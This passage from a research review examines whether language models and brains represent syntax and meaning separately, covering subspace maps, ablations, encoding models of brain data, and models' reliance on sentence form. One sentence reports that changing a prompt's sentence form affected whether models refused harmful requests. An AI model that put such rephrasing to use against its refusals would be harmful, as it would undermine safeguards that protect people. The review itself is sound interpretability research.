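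- **Reassigning units** only changes their order, so it succeeds only if syntax and meaning depend on different units.
- **Rotating** can combine units but preserves all distances and angles, as in the 45-degree example.
- **General linear maps** can also stretch and skew the space, as long as the change is reversible. They can separate directions that are not at right angles.

Each kind includes the ones above it, so the simplest kind that works shows how the model arranges the two functions.

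To train the maps, the researchers took 3,900 sentences with known paraphrases and had Gemini write a sentence with the same structure but different words for each. The syntax block's training loss was:

loss = −log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ)]

Here z is the syntax block for a sentence, z⁺ is the block for its same-structure partner, and each z⁻ is the block for an unrelated sentence. The function sim measures similarity, and the constant τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when z is closer to z⁺ than to the z⁻ blocks. The meaning block has the same loss, with the paraphrase as the partner.

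The test used 627 new sentences from a brain-imaging study. For each one, the researchers mixed one same-structure sentence with 70 paraphrases and checked whether it was the nearest match in the syntax block and in the meaning block. They then did the reverse, with one paraphrase among 70 same-structure sentences. The syntax score is

(accuracy of syntax block − accuracy of meaning block) / accuracy of syntax block

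If the syntax block found the same-structure sentence 80 percent of the time and the meaning block 20 percent, the score would be 0.75. The meaning score swaps the roles. These are the scores when only the single nearest match counts:

| Model | Score | Reassigned units | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
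| Pythia-410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing rotation. In Pythia-410M, the general map did no better on meaning than rotation did. The low scores for reassigned units suggest, but don't prove, that syntax and meaning share units. Trying every possible assignment is impossible, and the approximate search used instead may have missed better ones. The scores are also ratios, so a block can score well even if it rarely finds the right sentence.

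Shared words may explain part of the result. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often repeat words from the original, but consider the syntax result more striking because same-structure sentences rarely have the same token in the same position. Yet in one of their examples, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting", both sentences contain "through", "their" and "when". The researchers averaged the activity over all tokens, so shared words could make the sentences similar wherever they appeared. A better test would use same-structure sentences whose function words also differ.

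### Evidence from changed behaviour

Saha and colleagues show that a trained map can separate information about syntax and meaning in language models. They did not ablate anything in these models, so their result does not show that the models' behaviour depends on syntax and meaning separately.

Their clearest ablations are in small recurrent networks, which process input one step at a time and have 256 units each. In one task, a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicates which of the two to judge. The researchers trained ten such networks and found the relevant subspaces with general linear maps. The table shows average accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

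| Subspace removed | Motion judgments | Colour judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Everything else | 72.4 | 72.0 |

This is a clear double dissociation. Its score is the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended loss, here 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28. Neither ablating units nor rotating first scored much above zero at any subspace size. In separate networks trained on eleven tasks, two unrelated tasks scored 0.00 when the researchers chose units by their activity, 0.37 with rotation and 0.47 with a general map.

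The motion and colour networks also show that a direction can carry information but have little effect on behaviour. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing only one direction for each sentence, as Acevedo and colleagues did, might likewise leave a language model's behaviour nearly unchanged.

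The behavioural evidence in language models is less complete. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing linear information about parts of speech made several models much worse at predicting text, while erasing a random subspace had little or no effect. A different erasure method did even more damage, so the size of the effect depends partly on the method. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that removing part-of-speech information hurts the prediction of function words more than that of nouns and verbs. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), adding a direction for tense or aspect changed the grammar of a model's text, and the tense and aspect directions were nearly at right angles. These experiments show that grammatical directions affect behaviour, but they don't establish a double dissociation, because none of them also tests a meaning direction and finds that removing it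 has the reverse effect.

### Whether the map creates the separation

A flexible enough map can find structure that a network doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that reversible maps of unrestricted form can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. With such maps, even untrained language models appeared to implement an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. Saha and colleagues allow only linear maps, which rules out this extreme case.

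But linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). They trained a map on Pythia-1B that rotates the model's activity and applies a general linear transformation to only two dimensions. Copying one mapped value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man made a plural verb more likely. The map had linked a direction that distinguishes the subjects' gender to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Rotation alone had a weaker effect, though Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also create such links under stricter conditions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a similar illusion involving directions that the model normally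 leaves inactive.

Ablation can expose these false links. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions that seemed to control whether the model carries a one when it adds two numbers. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so they contributed little, if anything, to the model's performance. The motion and colour subspaces pass this test, because removing them badly impairs the matching judgment.

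The language result doesn't involve copying values, so it can't fail in exactly this way, but it has a related weakness. A general linear map can magnify differences too small to matter to the model. Some of the maps that Saha and colleagues trained on vision models stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others. Rotations can't stretch anything, so the rotation scores are more trustworthy evidence for language. Rotations can still overfit, since a rotation of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 units has almost 1.3 million adjustable angles. But the test sentences came from a different source than the training sentences, so overfitting is unlikely to explain scores this high.

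Saha and colleagues also ran controls for the flexibility of the learned maps. In the motion and colour networks, learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Pairs of tasks that share most of their computation never scored above about 0.05. Shuffling the labels also removed the separation in a vision model. These are good controls, but none used a language model. It would be easy to add one that does, by shuffling the paraphrases and same-structure partners before training.

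### Part-of-speech patterns as a measure of syntax

A part-of-speech pattern lists the grammatical type of each word but not how the words group into phrases. Acevedo and colleagues point out that two sentences can therefore share a pattern but differ in structure. For example, "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She read the book about the war" have the same pattern, but "with a knife" describes the cutting, while "about the war" describes the book. They checked a sample of sentences from every pattern and found that each pattern tended to have a single structure, so ambiguity probably didn't distort their results much.

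A more serious problem is that sentences with the same syntactic pattern also have the same number of words, with determiners and prepositions in the same places. The model's representations of these sentences were already very similar in the earliest layers, where it has had little opportunity to work out phrases. Much of the syntax vector may therefore encode the order of parts of speech.

The distance between related words is also usually the same in sentences with the same pattern. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that this distance and the variety of words that head a grammatical relation together predict most of the variation in how well a probe recovers the relation. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as unclear whether syntax probes detect abstract structure or simpler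 cues. The usual measures may miss some structure. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that 13 models encode grammatical groupings that a standard annotation of links between words leaves out.

Patterns also miss who does what. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same words and the same pattern, so only the role of each noun separates their meanings. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat syntax as a set of such roles. They approximate a model's activity E by combining a vector f for each word with a vector r for its role:

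E ≈ W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b convert the result into the model's coordinates. To move "polite" to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the edit subtracts the part for "polite" as the object's adjective and adds the part for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The edit changes every unit by a precise amount, so it doesn't assume that any unit is specialized.

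Such an edit works if OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b then responds as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the model was asked to change the tense of a sentence, the edits worked for 98 percent of moved adjectives, 96 percent of relative clauses and 89 percent of prepositional phrases. Across 31 kinds of edit in language, arithmetic, logic and code, the average success rate was 90 percent. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed. This is the best evidence here that a large language model relies on grammatical structure that is spread over many units.

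McCoy and colleagues separate a word from its role, but this doesn't separate syntax from meaning, because both the word and its role contribute to what the sentence means. Moving "polite", for example, also changes who is polite. If models combine words and roles in this way, adding one syntax vector to one meaning vector can describe a sentence only approximately.

### What this means for the brain

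Imaging studies have found no language area that responds to structure but not to word meaning. In *Syntactic processing engages the semantic control network*, Chang, Jefferies and Jackson (2026) report a meta-analysis in which demanding syntax engaged areas that help people select the right meaning, including the inferior frontal gyrus and the left posterior temporal cortex. Saha and colleagues argue that such overlap doesn't rule out a separation at another level. The two-unit example supports them, since every neuron in an area could likewise respond to both syntax and meaning while the two remained separable in the activity of the whole population.

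The same reasoning weakens the argument that syntax and meaning are inseparable in the brain because no patients have lost only syntax. A stroke destroys tissue, which is like removing units, so if the two functions shared the same neurons, it would impair both even if they were separate directions.

However, removing an objection to separate directions in the brain doesn't show that they exist. Researchers could look for them by training a rotation on activity patterns across voxels or electrodes, then testing it on new sentences and with shuffled labels as a control. Voxels are a poor starting point because each averages over many neurons, which may cancel out the differences that define a direction. Recordings from many single neurons would be better, and Jamali and colleagues have made such recordings in awake patients, in a part of the left frontal lobe that overlaps the language network.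 Success would show only that syntax and meaning can be read out separately. Testing whether people use them separately would require disabling a direction across many neurons, which neither lesions nor ordinary brain stimulation can do.

A brain organized this way would still have no area for syntax. Saha and colleagues point out that specialized neurons have practical advantages, such as shorter wiring, because other circuits need to connect only to the neurons for one function. Neuroscientists who look for a syntax area are usually looking for that kind of specialization, and finding separate directions would not weaken the imaging evidence against it.

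## Comparing language models with brain recordings

Using a localizer from neuroscience on language models makes sense only if the models resemble the brain in the ways the localizer depends on. The usual evidence for a resemblance is that researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict how the brain's language network responds to a sentence.

### Predicting brain responses from a model

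An encoding model is a formula that predicts brain activity from a language model's activity. For a single voxel, it has the form

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is the activity of one of the model's n units for a sentence. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that best fit the voxel's recorded responses to some of the sentences, often 80 percent. They then predict the voxel's responses to the remaining sentences and score the predictions by their correlation with the recordings. Even a perfect model would score well below 1 because the recordings are noisy. Researchers estimate the highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from how well other people's recordings predict a person's responses.

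We can learn little about individual units from the score. In the earlier two-unit example, one unit had the value s + m and the other s − m, where s was the subject's grammatical number and m the topic. Suppose a voxel's response is 3s + m. Weights of 2 and 1 on these units predict it perfectly, because 2(s + m) + (s − m) = 3s + m. A layer with one unit for s and another for m predicts it equally well, with weights of 3 and 1. A model can therefore predict brain responses whether or not it has the specialized units that a localizer is designed to find.

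### Altering the sentences

In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested what these predictions depend on. They used brain recordings from 10 people who had read 627 ordinary sentences in short passages. They fitted the formula to GPT-2 XL's activity for some of these sentences, then gave the model altered versions of the rest. The people had read only the originals.

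| Text given to the model | Correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Seven swaps of neighbouring words | 0.29 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

The score for the original sentences is slightly above the estimated noise ceiling of 0.32, so the ceiling is only approximate. Reversing the word order lowered the score by about 24 percent, and removing the content words lowered it by about 83 percent. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the similarity between model and brain comes mainly from word meaning and much less from syntax.

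The comparison is uneven because removing a sentence's content words removes most of its structure as well as its meaning. A sentence about beekeepers, for example, becomes "in every to that". A jabberwocky version would have been a better test of structure alone, but the study didn't include one. The researchers acknowledge that scrambling may also remove less structure than intended, because GPT-2 XL still has access to every word and might partly reconstruct the original order. Beekeepers, plants and pollen also usually fit together in only one plausible way, so word order adds little to the meaning.

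High scores can also come from the design of the test. The model received the earlier sentences of each passage as context. When the researchers both fitted and tested the formula on random word lists with this context, it scored unexpectedly well. Lists from the same passage shared some of their context, so the formula may have scored well by identifying the passage. But the alterations ranked similarly across four versions of the analysis, so this problem probably doesn't explain the large effect of content words.

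### Training models on only syntax or only meaning

When researchers alter the input of a trained model, they can't tell what information the model reconstructs. In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023) instead removed the information before training. They made two versions of a large collection of novels. One kept only the content words. The other replaced each word and punctuation mark with a code for its part of speech, its grammatical features (such as plural or past tense) and the number of phrases that end there. They trained a small GPT-2 and a GloVe model on each version. GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

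To check the separation, the researchers tried to recover grammatical and meaning categories from the models' activity. They recovered the grammatical category from the syntax models over 95 percent of the time and the meaning category about 25 percent of the time (chance was 16 percent). They recovered the meaning category from the meaning models over 80 percent of the time, but also the grammatical category 45 percent of the time. The meaning models contained a fair amount of grammar because content words still show number and tense.

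The researchers then used the models to predict brain recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Both kinds of model predicted activity across a wide network in both hemispheres. To compare where each kind did best, the researchers took the 10 percent of voxels with the highest scores for each, then divided the number of voxels in both sets by the number in at least one. With GPT-2, this overlap was 0.20 in the left hemisphere and 0.60 in the right. If the two sets are the same size, they share a third of their voxels on the left and three quarters on the right.

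Adding the syntax model to the meaning model improved predictions in a few areas, including the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus. Adding the meaning model to the syntax model improved them almost everywhere, including those same areas. Pasquiou and colleagues therefore don't claim that any area handles only syntax. They propose that sensitivity to syntax is widespread but peaks where older studies had located syntax. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two sides of the imaging dispute. It comes partly from one side, since the senior author, Christophe Pallier, led the French phrase-length study.

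The sound of speech may explain some of the syntax peaks. Speakers often mark the end of a phrase with a pause or a change in pitch, and the superior temporal gyrus also processes sound. The analysis controlled for loudness, word rate and word frequency, but not pitch.

### Sentences with the same words in different roles

Ordinary text rarely tests whether a model and a brain represent who did what to whom in similar ways. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) uses 108 sentences written for this purpose, divided into six groups with similar words within each group. One group includes "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and a version in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people read the sentences in a high-resolution scanner.

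The researchers compared similarities instead of fitting an encoding model. For every pair of sentences, they measured how alike the two patterns of brain activity were and how alike a model's two vectors were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Across all 5,778 pairs, five transformers did no better on average in the language network than a method that averages word vectors. The table shows the results for the 918 pairs within a group, where the words alone don't help.

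| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the language network |
|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 |
| People's own similarity ratings | About 0 |
| Graphs of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 |

A negative value means the pairs a method treats as most alike tend to produce less similar brain activity. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a representation like the brain's.

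The human ratings make this conclusion doubtful. People who rated the same pairs clearly understood them, yet their ratings matched the brain recordings hardly better than the transformers did. The researchers suggest that rating many similar pairs side by side encouraged people to read them differently. Even so, a measure on which human judgments score zero is a weak test of whether a model represents meaning as people do.

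The result also doesn't show that language models fail to represent the roles. When asked to rate the pairs, GPT-4 gave ratings that correlated with people's at 0.84, higher than any other method, and the role-based method relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. Comparing whole vectors gives every unit similar weight, so it can hide information that occupies only a few directions. McCoy and colleagues found that editing a word's role inside a model changes the model's output as expected, which is more direct evidence that models use role information.

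### Brain prediction after damage to a model

These comparisons all use intact models, but in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of six models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters and measured how much worse they then predicted brain recordings. The recordings came from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language.

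The researchers trained each model further on each language and estimated every parameter's importance by multiplying its value by its gradient. They then set to zero the top 1 percent of the parameters that mattered in all three languages. On average, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60 percent.

This number is weak evidence of what those parameters do, because removing them destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In one Qwen model, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, while guessing at random among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general damage may explain part of the loss. They also removed random parameters as a control, but that would isolate the role of the shared parameters only if both removals harmed text prediction equally. They recommend matching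 the harm in future work.

About 40 percent of the correlation remained even in models this badly damaged, so a model can evidently predict some brain activity without being able to process language. This fits earlier findings, which Fodor and colleagues cite, that untrained transformers can sometimes predict brain activity well.

Removing parameters that mattered mainly for one language is more informative, because the models kept working. In the Mistral model that the researchers describe in detail, each removal made predictions of brain activity worse, most of all for native speakers of the matching language. Removing English parameters also hurt predictions more for French speakers than for Chinese speakers, and removing French parameters hurt them more for English speakers than for Chinese speakers. The same method could compare syntax with meaning if researchers could first find parts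 of a model that serve each.

A different approach compares damaged models with stroke patients. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disrupted layers of a model that can name pictures and complete sentences. They had already built formulas that use the kinds of errors a patient makes to estimate where the patient's brain is damaged. They fed the model's errors into these formulas and compared the estimated damage with the actual damage of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. The estimated and actual damage matched better than chance in 67 percent of the picture tests and 68 percent of the sentence tests.

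This doesn't show that the model's layers correspond to brain areas, and Fridriksson and colleagues don't claim that the mechanisms are the same. The formulas could link patients' errors to the location of their damage, and the five matched patients were among those used to build them. An invented list of errors could therefore pass the same test if it resembled those patients' errors closely enough.

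### One distributed code

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that brains and language models both represent language as patterns of activity across many units, each of which responds to a mixture of features. They also argue that both learn these patterns from language in context, without separate systems for grammar and meaning. They claim only that brains and models share a format, and accept that encoding models can't show that a brain and a transformer use the same algorithm.

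Nastase and colleagues expect syntax and meaning to be "widespread, co-localized, and functionally entangled" in the brain. On this view, neuroscientists have failed to separate the two because the division exists in linguistic theory but not in the brain. Nastase and colleagues cite the phrase-length results of Shain and colleagues, and point out that some attention heads that seem to identify a verb's object are also influenced by whether that object is plausible.

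If Nastase and colleagues are right, a localizer that looks for syntax units will mostly find units that respond to both syntax and meaning. That is plausible, given how poorly Saha and colleagues could separate the two by reassigning units. Syntax and meaning could still be separable, because Nastase and colleagues describe syntactic and semantic relations as different directions in the space of activity. Testing whether a language model uses those directions independently requires ablation rather than encoding models.

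A shared format is also compatible with specialization on a larger scale. Han and colleagues found largely separate units for language and reasoning in models that all learned from text in the same general way.

### Voxels and units

The localizer works in the brain partly because neurons that are close together often respond alike, as Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) explain in *TopoLM*. Each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which would erase most preferences if neighbouring neurons didn't share them.

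Neighbouring units in an ordinary language model have no such relationship. Unit 500 is next to unit 501 only because of how the software numbers them. A programmer could renumber the units, rearrange their connections to match, and get the same output. Averaging over a block of neighbouring units would therefore combine unrelated responses.

Neuroscientists can use location to check a localizer's results. They can question a single responding voxel in an odd place, and can ask whether responses cluster in similar areas in different people. A unit's position in a model can't be used this way, so a list of the 1,310 highest-ranking units looks much the same whether or not the localizer worked.

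Researchers can build a spatial layout into a model. Rathi and colleagues placed units on a two-dimensional grid and trained the model both to predict text and to make nearby units respond similarly. The units formed clusters resembling those in the brain's language system. *Topoformer* (2025) describes how to create spatial organization by limiting which units can connect. Localizer results from such models might be easier to compare with brain maps, but they may not apply to models without a built-in layout.

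Language models are easier to study than brains in another respect, because researchers can read the exact positive or negative value of every unit. *What insights can fMRI offer into the structure and function of midtier visual areas* explains that the fMRI signal mixes excitation with inhibition.

A model could predict activity in the brain's language network up to the noise ceiling without having any specialized units, and even perfectly specialized units wouldn't guarantee good predictions. Predicting brain activity well therefore can't justify using a brain-imaging localizer on a language model. Researchers have to validate the design in the model itself, with new sentences and well-controlled ablations.

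## Errors that models make by relying on sentence form

Searching for units that make a model respond to form is worthwhile only if models do respond to form when they should respond to meaning. Researchers test this by changing either a sentence's wording or its meaning while keeping the other the same, and checking which one the model's answer follows.

### Shortcuts in judging entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models were solving it with three shortcuts:

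| Shortcut | A sentence implies | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of it | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

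The standard training data contained little evidence against these shortcuts. It had 2,158 examples that fitted the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it.

The HANS test has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. Shortcuts based on sentence form give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. All four models tested, including BERT, almost always answered that the first sentence implied the second. Their accuracy was nearly perfect when that was true and mostly below 10 percent when it wasn't. Online volunteers averaged 76 percent and did about equally well on both halves, so their mistakes didn't come from the shortcuts.

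BERT scored 0 percent on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet the same version of BERT does well at subject-verb agreement, which requires finding the subject, so it probably had the grammatical information but hadn't learned to use it for this task. Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data (an 8 percent increase) mostly fixed the problem. But when the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the added examples, BERT sometimes adopted a new shortcut. It scored 0 percent on passive sentences that did imply the second sentence, apparently because most of the passives it had trained on didn't.

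McCoy and colleagues call all three shortcuts syntactic, but the word-overlap shortcut ignores syntax. A model that used the grammar of "was paid by" would avoid the mistake. Some errors that look like too much reliance on form may therefore come from too little syntactic processing, in which case ablating syntax units would make them worse. Kumon and Yanaka amplified attention heads that help link separated parts of a sentence, such as "what" and "eat" in "What did the dog eat?" As this would predict, Gemma 3 1B's score on HANS rose slightly, from 52.3 to 54.9 percent, where guessing gives 50. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) also found that models neglected structure, relying more on which events were plausible as clauses were nested more deeply.

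Larger models did not automatically do better on HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 52 percent without examples in its prompt and 73 percent with them.

### Five versions of a question

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) looks for a different shortcut, in which a model guesses a question's subject area from its syntactic template. A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech, which is easy to count in training data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

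Shaib and colleagues call a template t falsely predictive of a subject area d when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

P(t | d) ≫ P(t)

A sentence template might account for 30 percent of geography questions but only 2 percent of all questions (invented numbers). A model could then treat the template as a sign of geography. It would then make errors on questions about other topics that use the same template, such as answering "France" to a question about food in Paris.

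To detect this, the researchers wrote five versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Original | Original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Reversed or broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Lost |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

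A model that relies on meaning should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. A model that relies on the template should also answer "France" to the antonym and disfluent versions, and may fail on the paraphrase.

The design resembles the localizer's four conditions. The exact version corresponds to an ordinary sentence. The disfluent version keeps structure and removes most meaning, as jabberwocky does, but it uses real words, like the nonsensical sentences Kauf and colleagues showed to people in a scanner. The paraphrase has no counterpart in the localizer, since none of the four conditions changes a sentence's structure while keeping its meaning.

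The five versions include no counterpart to the word list, such as "clouded Paris sit quickly". Without one, we can't tell whether a model answers "France" to the disfluent version because of the template or just because that version contains "Paris".

### Training OLMo-2 on artificial statements

Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own template, so a statement about a country could read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The models then had to complete statements written either in the template for that kind of fact or in one from another subject area. The table shows the average results, in percent, for the three instruction-trained models, which have 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

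| Version | Template from the same area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 | 44 |
| Synonym | 92 | 42 |
| Antonym | 91 | 49 |
| Disfluent | 20 | 25 |
| Paraphrase | 71 | 52 |

Accuracy fell by 42 to 50 points when the exact, synonym or antonym version used a template from another subject area. Larger models were more accurate on paraphrases from the same area (84 percent for the largest, 53 percent for the smallest), but greater size did not reduce the drop in accuracy when the template came from another area. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a false association between syntax and subject area, and that syntax can override meaning.

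The experiment clearly shows that the models learned to associate wording with a kind of fact. It is weaker evidence that syntax overrides meaning, because the researchers deliberately wrote neutral statements that don't specify which fact should complete them, so the template was the main clue. When one model had to complete a statement about Catalonia in wording used for facts about what kind of thing something is, it answered "province". The researchers expected "Spain" and counted this as an error, but the answer was sensible given what the model had learned.

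The antonym result also has a simpler explanation. One antonym version reads "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment means much the same as having an association, so a model that relied on meaning could also answer "France".

The low scores on disfluent prompts are stronger evidence against the idea that part-of-speech sequences trigger the answers. These prompts have the same sequence as the exact versions, yet accuracy was only 20 percent. Shaib and colleagues suggest that meaning still affects the models' answers when a prompt makes no sense. The models may instead have learned a frame of particular function words. The antonym version above keeps "is", "to" and "a" from the original statement, while the disfluent version ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under") keeps only "to". Changing the function words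 but not the content words would help separate these explanations.

### Tests on GPT-4o and Llama 4

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't trained, using prompts from a public collection for instruction training. These are the results for the synonym version, in percent. In Sentiment140, the model classifies a short post as positive, negative or neutral, and E-SNLI is a natural language inference task.

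| Model | Sentiment140, same area | Sentiment140, other area | E-SNLI, same area | E-SNLI, other area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 | 48 | 61 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 44 | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 | 44 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 | 33 | 84 | 81 |

Llama-4-Maverick's E-SNLI score changed by no more than 4 points in any version. On Sentiment140, its synonym score didn't change, but its antonym score fell from 67 to 22 percent.

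These results are much weaker evidence than the training experiment because the researchers used the models' own answers to define "same area" and "other area". They didn't know which templates the models had seen with which inputs, so they counted a template as belonging to the same area if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and to another area if it answered incorrectly. A model that fails on the exact wording will often fail on a close synonym too. The scores would then differ even if the model had never associated a template with a subject, much as double dipping creates differences in brain imaging.

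The numbers of prompts also seem to have been very small, since GPT-4o-mini's four same-area scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one eighth (100, 50, 25 and 88 percent) and its four other-area scores are all multiples of one ninth. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on the collection. They didn't test reasoning models.

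Shaib and colleagues also found that changes in sentence form affected whether models refused harmful requests.

### Memorized facts and repaired questions

A model might answer "France" to every version because it strongly associates Paris with France. Shaib and colleagues predict that a model relying on this memorized association would score high whichever area the template came from. OLMo-2's accuracy fell by half with templates from other areas, so memorization can't fully explain its results. They interpret Llama 4's steady E-SNLI scores as a sign of memorization, but the model may have recognized the task from the two sentences and the answer options, whatever the wording of the question.

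A model may also infer what the user meant. Someone who types "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has probably made a mistake, and "France" is a reasonable guess at what they wanted. This explanation is plausible because GPT-5.1 recovered a surprising amount of meaning from Lupyan and Yang's nonsense passages. Researchers could test it by also asking models whether each question makes sense. A model that identifies a question as nonsense but still answers it is making a different error from one that relies on sentence form, if it is making an error at all.

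No published study seems to have tested the five versions on a model released in 2026. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the antonym version. It tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then on negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of originally correct answers stayed the same after the negation, with about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

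Yoon and colleagues found that recent models still often fail to respond to a change in meaning when most of the wording stays the same. But the models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, which fits a strong association between "Spain" and "Madrid" better than reliance on a sentence template. The researchers also examined the internal workings of four of the models. They found that negation mainly suppresses the original answer and promotes an alternative such as "Paris", and that the models fail when the suppression is too weak.

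### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested 23 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. For each dilemma, the models had to agree or disagree with a proposed decision written in four forms, including "they should" and "they should not" do something. Elkins and Chun counted disagreeing with "should not" as endorsing the action. They measured the gap between the forms with the highest and lowest endorsement rates. A gap of 0 means the form made no difference.

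The average gap was 0.52. It was 0.81 for small open models and 0.36 for commercial models from both the United States and China. The gap was 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.20 for GPT-5.1 and 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 0.48 in its ordinary version and 0.23 in its reasoning version, but reasoning reduced the gap less in other models and sometimes increased it.

Elkins and Chun suggest that models respond to the action and ignore the "not". Their data would fit equally well if some models disagreed with almost anything. The small open models disagreed with 71 percent of the "should" proposals and 80 percent of the "should not" proposals. A model that always disagreed would get the maximum gap of 1 even if it understood every word. Rejecting both "they should" and "they should not" is also consistent if one thinks the action is allowed but not required. *Framing Instability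 in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues more generally that different answers to two wordings aren't evidence of failure if the wordings can reasonably mean different things.

### Mathematics problems in unfamiliar wording

Mathematics problems avoid this ambiguity because rewording a problem does not change its answer if the quantities and the question stay the same. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether unfamiliar phrasing explains the errors that five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, make on four sets of word problems.

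They first scored the complexity of each problem, using a theory of how hard sentences are for people to process:

score = I/D + S/L + D

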